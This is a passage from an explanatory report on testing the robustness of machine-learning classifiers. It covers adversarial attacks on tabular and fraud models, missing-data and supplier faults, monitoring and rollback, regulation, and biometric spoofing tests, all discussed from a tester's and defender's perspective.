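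*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) applies the same attack to a wider range of models, including two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These two learn general patterns from artificial tables, then classify a new record using labelled examples that the operator supplies with it. The table shows how often some of the tested models caught the records they should catch.

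| Model | Bad loans caught: no attack | Bad loans caught: attack | Phishing sites caught: no attack | Phishing sites caught: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 10.6% |
| Random forest (trees) | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% |
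| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% |

STG and RLN caught about the same share of bad loans before they were attacked, but different shares under attack. The comparison probably makes the tree models look slightly more robust than they are, because the gradient part of the attack doesn't work on them.

The best defence for the foundation models was to replace some of their labelled examples with altered ones, which raised the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 caught under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%. Retraining the model raised it only to 12.0%. Foundation models may also help attackers, because they need few examples and so make convenient substitutes for the classifier being attacked. Loans that Djilani and colleagues altered to fool TabPFNv2 cut the share of bad loans that XGBoost caught from 67.9% to 32.7%.

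The result also depends on how long the search runs. On the phishing data, the share of sites that the foundation models still caught fell by more than half when the genetic algorithm ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. A tester should therefore extend the search until the result stops getting worse.

Trying several attack methods matters at least as much. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a tree model that detects network intrusions and was right on 99.3% of 1,000 sample records. One attack method changed none of its predictions, while another, designed for tabular data, changed 89.2% of them in under a fifth of a second.

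Silva and colleagues combine such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. With methods adapted to tabular data, the model scored 65 on average, but only 13 when they counted just the strongest methods. With the original methods, most of them designed for images, the corresponding scores were 83 and 73. These scores were higher because almost all the records these methods produced were unrealistic, and the score heavily discounts such records. A developer who used only the original methods would have classed a fragile model as robust. The adapted methods still don't fully check relations between features, so a real intruder may not be able to make all the changes these methods found.

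### What can a proof add?

Even a long search can miss a change that would alter a decision. Formal verification tries to prove that no such change exists within stated limits. It suits tree models quite well because each tree has a finite number of possible outputs.

Suppose a loan model adds the outputs of two trees and approves anyone who scores at least 0.70:

| Tree | Condition | Output if true | Output if false |
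|---|---|---|---|
| Income tree | Declared income is at least $4,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Loan tree | Loan is at most $9,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

An applicant who declares $3,400 and asks for $10,000 scores 0.30. Assume she could declare up to $3,900 and accept a loan as small as $8,000. The income tree still gives her 0.10 and the loan tree gives her at most 0.35, which proves that no combination of income and loan within those limits can score more than 0.45. If she could declare $4,000, however, she would score 0.75 and pass.

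Adding up the best output of each tree is quick, but it can raise false alarms. If one tree gives its best output only for loans above $9,000 and another only for loans below that, no applicant can get both. To avoid these false alarms, the verifier has to check which outputs can occur together. With 100 trees of eight outputs each, there are 8^100 combinations. Software can rule out many at once, but it may not finish in a reasonable time. Relations such as the instalment formula make the calculation harder. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, notes that methods with provable guarantees often scale poorly to data with many columns and mixed rules.

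A completed proof covers only one version of the model, the records the verifier checked and the limits he set. It doesn't show that $3,900 was the right limit for declared income or that the original refusal was correct. It also doesn't cover an applicant who uses a stolen identity and so changes features that the verifier treated as fixed. If the developers retrain the model, they need a new proof.

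### Is robustness worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris doubt that most companies need robust models. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, they argue that attacks on most models are too rare to justify the loss of accuracy that robustness usually brings.

They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error on an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on anything else. The expected cost per input is then

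cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp for the ordinary model

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z) for the robust model

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the two models perform equally well when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, setting the two costs equal gives

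z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The sceptics are clearly right about a low-stakes model like this invented one, which sorts customers' emails by department with 95% accuracy. One email in 10,000 is a deliberate attempt to reach the wrong department, and a successful one causes no more trouble than any other misdirected email. The company should therefore give up no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. Even if attempts became a hundred times as common, the limit would be just under one percentage point.

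For a fraud model with the same accuracy, where 0.5% of payments are attacks and missing one costs 40 times as much as an ordinary error, a robust model would be worthwhile if it lost less than 15.9 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that banks and governments are exceptions, as are companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

The figure of 15.9 points is too high, though, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite evidence that attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeed at most 33% of the time. At 33%, the break-even loss falls to 4.7 points. If attacks succeeded no more often than the model makes ordinary errors, robustness would not justify any loss of accuracy. A constrained search helps to estimate this success rate, so it is worth running one before adopting a defence. On IEEE-CIS,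 for instance, the attack with frozen features changed only 4.3 decisions out of about 11,800, so adversarial training could have prevented very few changes, at least within that small budget.

The formula also treats the share of attacks as fixed, but that share can grow quickly once a trick spreads, in which case a robust model saves more than the formula suggests. The model saves less than the formula suggests if fraudsters can switch to an easier method, such as buying a stolen identity.

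The accuracy lost by making a model robust also varies more than the sceptical argument implies. In TabularBench, adversarial training raised the TabTransformer network's score for catching bad loans when there was no attack from 69.5% to 73.9%, but lowered the STG network's from 66.4% to 15.6%. These scores appear to cover only loans that the model should refuse, so TabTransformer may have improved partly by refusing more good borrowers. A bank would have to measure how many good borrowers the model refuses before adopting the defence.

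Fewer studies measure the damage in money. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to one study, of the 53 they examined, that measured success by how much the bank lost. Baviskar estimates that small changes to loan records increased a portfolio's expected loss by about 5%, but this assumes an attacker who knows the whole model.

Raff and colleagues recommend looking first for protection outside the model. They describe criminals in China who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government facial recognition check and collected $77 million through false invoices. They argue that registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been more reliable than a better face model. They also advise operators to have experts check a random sample of decisions to estimate how common attacks are. For the loan model in FraudBench, a bank could compare the cost of adversarial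 training with the cost of asking applicants for a payslip.

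## How can resilience to missing data, faults and sudden change be tested?

Asking for a payslip makes it harder to exaggerate an income, but it also gives the bank one more source that can fail. A classifier can make serious errors even when nobody is trying to fool it. The credit bureau may go offline or keep sending last month's records. A payroll company may switch from monthly to annual figures, so that an income of $3,000 arrives as $36,000. The bank may expand into a country where most applicants have no credit file. Some applicants may leave a field blank.

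Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network carries traffic for other firms' websites, describes such a failure in its bot detector, which gives every visit a score that customers can use to block automated traffic. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions, not an attack, put duplicate rows into the file that lists the detector's features. The detector uses about 60 features, but the faulty file exceeded the software's limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's software showed visitors error pages. The older version kept running but scored every visit zero, so websites with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real people.

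The error pages at least showed that something was broken. A score of zero looks like any other score.

### When a blank beats a bad answer

The two-feature loan model from an earlier section starts at a score of 0.42, adds 0.06 for each $1,000 of monthly income and 0.02 for each year at the current address, and approves applicants at 0.70. An applicant who earns $2,000 a month and has lived at her address for four years scores 0.62. If she leaves the income field blank and the software fills in the median income of $3,500, she scores 0.71 and is approved without entering any false information.

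Filling in missing values with a typical value does little harm when the values are missing by accident. But if a bank's applicants know it does this, anyone who earns less than the typical value has a reason to leave the income field blank. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $1,000 and $6,000, and the bank replaces blanks with the average, $3,500. The applicants who gain by leaving the field blank earn $2,250 on average. If the bank lowers the default to $2,250, those who still gain earn $1,625 on average. The bank can keep lowering the default this way, but some applicants will gain until it reaches $1,000, the lowest income.

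That default disadvantages people who have nothing to enter, such as recent immigrants without a credit file. When a value is missing, it is usually better to check the case another way than to fill in a number.

To test for this fault, a tester takes records that the model correctly refused, empties one field at a time and counts how many now pass. The test should include fields that users can empty indirectly, for example by covering the camera or denying the app access to their location. It should also run through the real app, because other software may turn a blank into a zero before the model receives it.

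### Breaking one source at a time

The same method works for faults that users don't cause. The tester keeps the model fixed, since a live model has to cope with an outage as it is, and breaks one input:

1. Measure both kinds of error on a set of labelled cases while everything works.
2. Remove a feature and let the service's own software fill the gap.
3. Restore it, then supply values that are an hour, a day or a month old.
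4. Supply values in the wrong unit.
5. Repeat the removal for each supplier, because an outage at the credit bureau removes all of the bureau's features at once.

Here are invented results for the bank in the first section, with 100 applicants it should refuse and 900 it should approve:

| Fault | False acceptances (of 100) | False rejections (of 900) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 45 | 53 |
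| Missed payments blank, filled with 0 | 31 | 22 | 53 |
| Missed payments six months old | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Annual income instead of monthly | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| Face similarity blank, filled with 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

When the data on missed payments disappears, the total stays at 53, although the bank now lends to almost four times as many people it should refuse. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this. The bank would also learn of some faults much sooner than others. If the face comparison fails, refused customers will phone within minutes. Customers are unlikely to complain about getting a loan, so the income fault could go unnoticed until borrowers stop paying.

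Delays do the most damage to counts of recent activity. If the count of applications from a phone updates only once an hour, someone can send a dozen applications between updates, and the model will receive a count of zero for each.

Testers should set the pass mark before they see the results. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a process from the French research programme Confiance.ai in which the tester first sets the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour for a given disturbance. The tester then applies the disturbance and compares the results with normal behaviour. If the model narrowly fails, the tester weakens the disturbance until the model passes. If it fails by a wide margin, the tester stops and reports the failure. A bank might find that its model fails with credit bureau data a month old but passes with data a week old. It would then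 need a rule that stops automatic approvals once the data is more than a week old. Awadid and Robert say the programme tried the process on industrial tasks such as weld inspection, but confidentiality prevents them from publishing the results.

### Gaps that follow a pattern

Real gaps in data tend to follow patterns, so deleting values at random, though easy, tends not to reproduce them. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 398 public census tables and tried to predict from the other columns which values were missing. For 91% of the columns with gaps, the predictions scored above 0.9 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Census tables may be an extreme case, since census forms often tell people to skip questions that don't apply to them.

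The researchers built a tool called SAVAGE, which looks for the pattern of errors in training data that most damages the finished model. It works like this:

1. The tester chooses a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or missing records) and a budget, such as 10% of the rows.
2. SAVAGE begins with patterns that depend on one column, such as age. It tunes each one, for instance by varying which ages lose their values and how often. For every variant it corrupts the data, runs the whole training process and measures the new model on test cases.
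3. It keeps the most damaging patterns and adds a second column to each, such as occupation.
4. It continues until another column does no further damage or the pattern reaches a set size.

SAVAGE needs only the final result of each run, so it works with any kind of model and any method of cleaning the data. The table shows its effect on the AUC of models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both models used an automatic tool to repair the missing values. The random columns show the worst result from 100 random tries.

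| Rows with missing values | Logistic regression: random | Logistic regression: SAVAGE | Neural network: random | Neural network: SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

When values were missing from a tenth of the rows in a damaging pattern, the logistic regression did little better than guessing. Deleting values at random from half the rows hardly affected it, so a test that only deletes values at random would miss this weakness. Wrong labels and missing records did even more harm than missing values when the same amount of data was corrupted.

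Experts who write patterns by hand can also miss the worst case. On health records of 905 people in India, a diabetes model had an F1 score of 0.95 with clean training data. A hand-made pattern from an earlier study lowered it to 0.88 with a 10% budget and 0.87 with a 30% budget. SAVAGE lowered it to 0.81 and 0.36 with the same budgets. Its pattern removed values from people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies.

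The main difference is that SAVAGE's pattern depended on the answer the model was supposed to predict. Few operators will lose data from 30% of their records in exactly the worst way, but milder versions are plausible. If a branch doesn't record the incomes of customers it knows to be reliable, the model learns to associate a blank income with repayment. New applicants can then leave the field blank to look more likely to repay.

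Methods that attach a margin of error to each prediction also became less reliable. One of them, designed to handle missing values, should produce ranges that contain the true answer 95% of the time. After SAVAGE removed about a fifth of the values in one column, the ranges contained it 89% of the time.

A search takes under 20 minutes on 30,000 mortgage records and would take an estimated 17.8 hours on all 3.2 million, but patterns found in a 1% sample were about as harmful when applied to the full data. The main limitation for an operator is that Zhu and colleagues corrupted training data, so their figures don't measure the effect of a supplier failing after release. A tester could run a similar search on the live inputs of a finished model, which should be faster because it requires no retraining.

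### Testing on the hardest cases

A sudden change can also bring in more people for whom the model already performs poorly. PiML's *Resilience* test measures performance on a difficult subset of records. It leaves the records unchanged, unlike the random-noise test from an earlier section, which alters them slightly. The toolbox offers four ways to choose the subset.

By default, the test selects the cases with the largest errors, which makes it nearly circular for measuring accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate and predicts the class with the higher estimated probability, it gets all of its worst 10% of cases wrong and half of its worst 20%. Every such model has the same result, so the test adds nothing to the overall accuracy figure.

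The "hard-sample" method is more useful because it finds the kinds of people who are hard to classify, rather than individual mistakes. The software trains a separate model, marks the 30% of test cases that this model handles worst, and trains another model to recognise such cases from their features. It then ranks everyone by predicted difficulty. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers, accuracy was around 50% among roughly the hardest third, about the same as a coin toss. This figure may be too low, because the ranking model was trained on the same cases it ranked and could have partly memorised which ones had gone wrong. Holding back some cases for the final measurement would avoid this.

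The other two methods form groups from the features alone. The first picks the records furthest from the average of the training data, as a rough stand-in for unfamiliar users. In the Taiwanese example, distance from the average was a poor guide to difficulty, because performance went up and down as this subset grew. The second divides the data into up to ten clusters of similar people and reports the cluster with the worst results.

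To find out what makes a subset difficult, PiML compares its features with those of the remaining cases. One of its measures is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two groups in band i. If 50% of the difficult cases but 20% of the others have a recent late payment, the index is 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2) − 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.42. For the Taiwanese customers, the largest value was about 0.55, for the latest repayment status. If something made late payments more common, such as a recession, the bank should expect more errors than its overall test result suggests.

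*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes measuring a model's worst result among all subpopulations of a given size. Operators often test a few named groups, such as women or people over 60, but the paper argues that the worst-affected people are often hard to name in advance because they are defined by a combination of race, income, gender and other variables. An operator could use this measure to estimate how high the error rate would be if some unknown tenth of its users became the majority.

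### Training on earlier months and testing on later ones

Splitting the data by time is closer to real use than the usual random split, which puts cases from every month in both the training and test data, so the model never has to predict future cases. With a time split, developers train on January to June, test on each later month, and plot the rates of false acceptances and false rejections. If false acceptances stay near 8 in 100 for three months and reach 14 by the sixth, the developers know roughly how often to retrain.

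The records must contain only what the bank knew on the day of each application. If developers look up an applicant's credit file today, it may include the default they are trying to predict. Borrowers also take time to default, so a bank that waits a year to see whether people repay can't test on applications from last month.

A time split covers only changes that have already happened. Developers can imitate the arrival of new users by leaving a whole group out of the training data, for example by training on people who applied at a branch and testing on those who used the app.

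### How fast does the service recover?

Some faults will get through whatever the tests show, so the time they last also matters. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, describes resilience as the ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures while critical business continues. Operators can time these stages. Cloudflare published the times of its failure in unusual detail:

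| Event | Time (UTC) | Since first errors |
|---|---|---|
| First errors reach visitors | 11:28 | – |
| Automated test detects a problem | 11:31 | 3 minutes |
| Engineers route two services around the fault | 13:05 | 1 h 37 min |
| Engineers focus on restoring the feature file | 13:37 | 2 h 9 min |
| Correct file goes out | 14:30 | 3 h 2 min |
| All services work again | 17:06 | 5 h 38 min |

Detection took three minutes, but finding the cause took about two hours, so an operator who measures only the time until the first alert would miss most of the delay. The system produced a new feature file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the service kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and the engineers suspected an attack.

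### What an alert can and can't catch

Almeida recommends basing alerts on decisions instead of scores, because attackers want to change decisions and a small shift in scores may mean nothing. In his example, a card company gets an alert if the rate of refused purchases over the past six hours is more than 20% below the same figure a week earlier.

Suppose the company expects 500 refusals in six hours. If refusals are independent, the count has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. A 20% fall means 100 fewer refusals, or about 4.5 standard deviations. Last week's count also varies, which reduces the margin to about 3.5 standard deviations. With four checks a day, the company can expect one false alarm in about three years.

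Now suppose fraudsters find a trick that turns 50 of those refusals into approvals. The count falls to 450, which is half the drop needed to trigger the alert, so in any one six-hour period the alert misses the trick about 96% of the time. If the fraud continues, random variation will probably trigger the alert once during the first week. After that, the previous week's count also includes the fraud, so the comparison no longer shows the drop. Fraud that grows slowly can go undetected from the start. If refusals fall by 5% a week, they will be down 40% after ten weeks without a single 20% drop from one week to the next.

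A slower alert with a fixed baseline would catch both. Over a week the company expects 14,000 refusals with a standard deviation of about 118, so a loss of 1,400 stands out. In practice the variation is larger, because refusals aren't independent. One criminal with a list of stolen cards can cause hundreds in an hour, and if that happened last week, an ordinary day will look like a sudden fall by comparison.

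Almeida also advises monitoring by segment. If all 50 approvals come from people who shop through a web browser, and that group normally has 80 refusals, its count falls to 30 and the alert goes off at once. Very small segments need a wider threshold. Where the company expects 25 refusals, a 20% fall is only five, or one standard deviation. Monitoring percentiles also helps, because a trick that only a few users know may move the top 1% of a feature's values but not its average.

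Alerts need to cover rises in refusals as well as falls. The bot detector's scores of zero, or the licence database in the first section, would have increased refusals.

### Switches, fallbacks and rollback

Once engineers know something is wrong, they need a response that works within minutes. Besides sending people to manual review, engineers can use Almeida's feature flags to make the approval threshold stricter, close the service temporarily, or switch to a simpler model that doesn't use the affected features.

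Each fallback has drawbacks. A stricter threshold refuses more good applicants. A simpler model may be too weak to be worth using, like the home-loan model that Kireev and colleagues tested without its exposed features. Manual review is limited by staffing. If 300 people apply an hour and reviewers can handle 20 an hour, a 40-minute outage creates ten hours of work. Someone who knows that checks are weaker during an outage may also wait for one, so testers should try as hard to fool the fallback as they do the main model.

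Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. Cloudflare's engineers stopped the system from producing new feature files, tested an old one and sent it out. The company normally distributes these files quickly so that it can respond to new kinds of bots, and this also allowed the faulty file to spread so far. It has since promised more emergency switches and says it will check its own files as strictly as data from users. A rule rejecting any file that suddenly doubles in size would have caught the faulty one.

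A rollback doesn't repair records the fault damaged. Failed checks may remain on the accounts of people the service wrongly refused, so engineers must remove those checks and decide the cases again. They also need to keep the wrong decisions out of the training data, or the next model may learn from them, as it would from false feedback. Frequent retraining, Almeida's long-term defence against manipulation, is too slow for an outage and can't restore a failed supplier.

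### Rehearsing a failure before release

Operators can practise all of this on a copy of the service. They replay a recorded day of applications, and somebody outside the response team simulates a supplier failure without telling the team when it will happen. An observer records the times of the first wrong decision, the first alert, the engineers' use of a switch, and the last wrong decision.

Suppose five people apply per minute, 90% of them deserve approval, and the fault makes the classifier refuse everyone. The bank then wrongly refuses 4.5 people a minute. If the alert takes 12 minutes and engineers need another eight to switch to manual review, the bank wrongly refuses 90 people before the fallback starts. Halving the time to the alert would prevent 27 of these refusals. The bank can use this calculation to compare spending on better alerts with spending on a faster switch to manual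 review.

The rehearsal should continue after the supplier's service returns. Cloudflare's dashboard became hard to reach again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the correct file had gone out, because a backlog of people were trying to log in at once. For an identity check, the observer should also check the next day whether the failures on affected users' records still count against them.

### The EU's AI Act

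The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, providers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against data poisoning and inputs meant to cause mistakes.

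Article 15 sets no maximum error rate or recovery time. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply these details. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider who follows these standards counts as meeting the Act's requirements, so the standards will probably determine which tests companies run.

The standards are late, and an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. High-risk systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim of the delay was to give companies access to the standards before the duties begin. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital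 omnibus* reported in July 2026 that further standards and the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still unfinished.

### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, three US federal regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that had applied to banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says testing may include running a model on data from later periods and assessing data quality. It says validation should generally come before a model's first use, and that banks should monitor whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

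The guidance covers conventional AI models, such as credit and fraud classifiers, but not generative AI. Regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

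In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for AI. The framework mainly addresses generative AI and agents that act on their own, and the OCC says the April guidance still governs other models. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

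The April guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It would therefore probably exclude a fallback such as "refuse any loan above $5,000 while the bureau is offline", even though a bank might use that rule to decide hundreds of applications during an outage. A bank that tests only what meets the definition could leave its fallback untested.

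## How are verification systems tested with people who try to fool them?

Even when an identity check's face model works well, a fraudster can fool the check in several ways, including through an untested fallback. Suppose a bank's face comparison wrongly matches only 1 stranger in 10,000. If a fraudster holds a photograph of a customer up to the camera, the comparison accepts it 90% of the time, because the photograph looks like her. He must also pass the liveness check. If it misses 10% of such photographs, 9% of his scans succeed. If the scan fails, he can still call the help desk from the earlier example, where one well-prepared impostor in ten succeeds. With one scan and one call, his chance of success is about 18%.

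The rate of 1 in 10,000 is still correct, but it describes strangers who show the camera their own faces. Tests on stored data leave out most of what determines a fraudster's chance of getting in, including the camera, the liveness check, the retry rule and the fallback. To measure the effect of these, testers need people who try to fool the system.

### Masks, photographs and screens

The main standard for such tests is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), usually known by its number, 30107-3. It covers presentation attacks, which happen in front of the sensor. Testers make the objects an attacker might use, such as printed photographs, videos on a tablet or silicone masks, and sort them into species. A species is everything made by one recipe, whoever's face it shows. Testers then present the objects to the system and calculate two rates:

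- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks with one species that the detector takes for honest users.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of honest presentations that the detector takes for attacks.

Both rates describe the attack detector alone. Testers can also evaluate the detector together with the capture software, or the full system. In a full-system test of an identity check, an attack succeeds only if the detector misses it and the face comparison also accepts it, so the fraudster's photograph would have an attack success rate of 9%. Because a system that refused everybody would have a perfect rate of 0%, ISO/IEC added a combined measure in 2023. It is the sum of the attack success rate and the false rejection rate, so a system that refuses everybody scores 100%.

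A buyer has to ask which parts of a verification system a supplier's certificate covers. The test laboratory iBeta, for instance, separates tests of the detector alone from tests that include data capture. Even a full-system result doesn't cover the help desk, because the standard excludes the overall security of a service.

The full-system rates are also a poor fit for age checks, because they apply to systems that compare a face with a stored one. A child wearing a false beard isn't trying to look like a particular person. Testers of age checks therefore have to define a successful attack themselves, and the simplest definition is that someone under the age limit passes the check.

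### Why testers report the worst kind of attack

ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species of attack, each presented 100 times. System 1 detects every attack from nine of the species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species. System 1 has the higher overall rate, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time.

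The average would be the right figure if attackers chose their methods at random. In the example, System 1 lets fewer attacks through only while fewer than 15% of attackers use the tenth species. Once attackers learn that this species works, that share could rise quickly.

Testers therefore rate each species separately and report the most successful one at a given attack potential, which reflects the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Without this grading, an expensive mask could determine the result for every product. For example, a system might miss 2% of the best attacks anyone could prepare at home in an afternoon and 30% of the best attacks by a professional mask maker. A social media platform would care mostly about the first figure, while a bank would care about both.

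The results depend on the tester as well as the product. Someone who has practised with a mask may succeed more often than a beginner, so two laboratories can measure different error rates for the same system. Laboratories also can't test every possible fake. A tester could define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint by varying the material, thickness, moisture and age, and ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of types do not carry over to another.

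### NIST's test of attack detectors

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) found in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that detection can vary greatly between kinds of attack. They ran 82 prototype detectors from 45 developers on stored images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 honest presentations. The attacks fell into nine categories, and NIST named only those that several developers detected well.

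The table covers attempts to impersonate somebody else, using still images. Each figure is the best that any detector achieved.

| Kind of attack | Attacks missed if the detector flags 1% of honest users | Honest users flagged if the detector misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
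| Unnamed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unnamed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Unnamed (type 4) | 13% | 20% |

The best results in different rows often come from different companies, so no buyer could get all of them in one product. An attacker would look for the weakness shown in the last row, where even the best detector would have to turn away one honest user in five to catch 99% of type 4 attacks.

The first two rows show how a small change can make an attack harder to detect. In the first row, the attacker's hands and the edges of the paper or tablet were visible. In the second, the image showed only the face, and every detector made more errors, some of them many more. A tester who always left the edges in view would overestimate how well a detector works.

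Detection was harder when people were trying to hide who they were. The best detector missed 62% of type 4 attacks of this kind when it could flag only 1% of honest users. Ngan and colleagues also found easy ways to improve the results. Many detectors did better with video than with a single image, and adding the scores of four good detectors worked better than the best single detector in every impersonation category.

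Current products may do better than these prototypes from early 2023. The test also left out extra sensors and instructions such as "turn your head", which a phone app can use as defences. It left out injection attacks too, so a real product could be less secure than its score suggests.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

A presentation test doesn't show whether a system resists injection, in which an attacker feeds a false image straight into the software, bypassing the camera. The attacker might install a virtual camera (a program that the app treats as a real camera), run the app on an emulator that imitates a phone, or tamper with the data the app sends.

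Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* that injection attacks are easier to repeat than presentation attacks. Somebody has to hold up each mask by hand, but an attacker who can push false data into a system can do so in bulk. This repetition makes the worst case more serious, because a script can exploit an injection method that works only once in a thousand attempts.

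The current standard for testing is CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024). CEN, the European standards committee, approved it for provisional use, initially for three years. In July 2026 it was still the only formal specification of its kind in operation, according to Biometric Update. It covers how to plan injection tests and requires testers to check that the system still accepts honest users. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attack testing and cryptographic components, among other things, so a buyer needs both injection tests and presentation attack tests.

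The laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in June, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, should follow in 2027. It will probably grade attacks by complexity, much as presentation attack tests grade them by attack potential.

### How many failed attacks are enough?

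Suppose testers make 300 attempts with one kind of attack and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, p is about 1%, or roughly 3/n. If the product gives each user five independent attempts, an attacker's chance of getting in at least once could be as high as 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%.

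| Attempts without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound for five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The bound holds only for the kind of attack the testers tried. If they divide 300 attempts equally among ten kinds, each gets 30, and the upper bound for each kind is 9.5%. To get a 1% bound for each, they need 3,000 attempts in total.

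Attempts must also be independent, but they rarely are. If ten people each try 30 times with the same mask, the 300 results may mostly repeat each other. If each person always gets the same answer, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%. Adding people and masks helps much more than repeating attempts.

These limits also apply to test results in advertising. According to Biometric Update, FaceTec, which sells face checks, announced that a laboratory had tried 48 injection attacks on its product and none had succeeded. If those were 48 independent attempts with one method, the method's true success rate could still be as high as 6%. If they were 48 different methods, a buyer would need to know how often the laboratory tried each one to interpret the 0% success rate.

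If testers instead measure whole transactions, and 300 different people each fail all five of their attempts, the upper bound is about 1% per transaction, not 4.9%.

### NIST's tests of age estimation

Age estimation can fail even when nobody wears a disguise, so a buyer first needs to know its ordinary error rates. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran age estimators on about eleven million official photographs. NIST keeps updating the report, which covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. The table shows the average absolute error, in years, of four of these algorithms for people aged 18 to 24.

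| Algorithm | Arrest photographs | Border crossings | Immigration applications | Visa photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics-001 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Regula-000 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| ROC-001 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Inbut-000 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

The last algorithm was off by 2.8 years on arrest photographs and by 10.5 years on visa photographs, and no algorithm was best on every type of photograph. The arrest and visa photographs differ in quality and in who appears in them, and a platform's selfies would differ from both.

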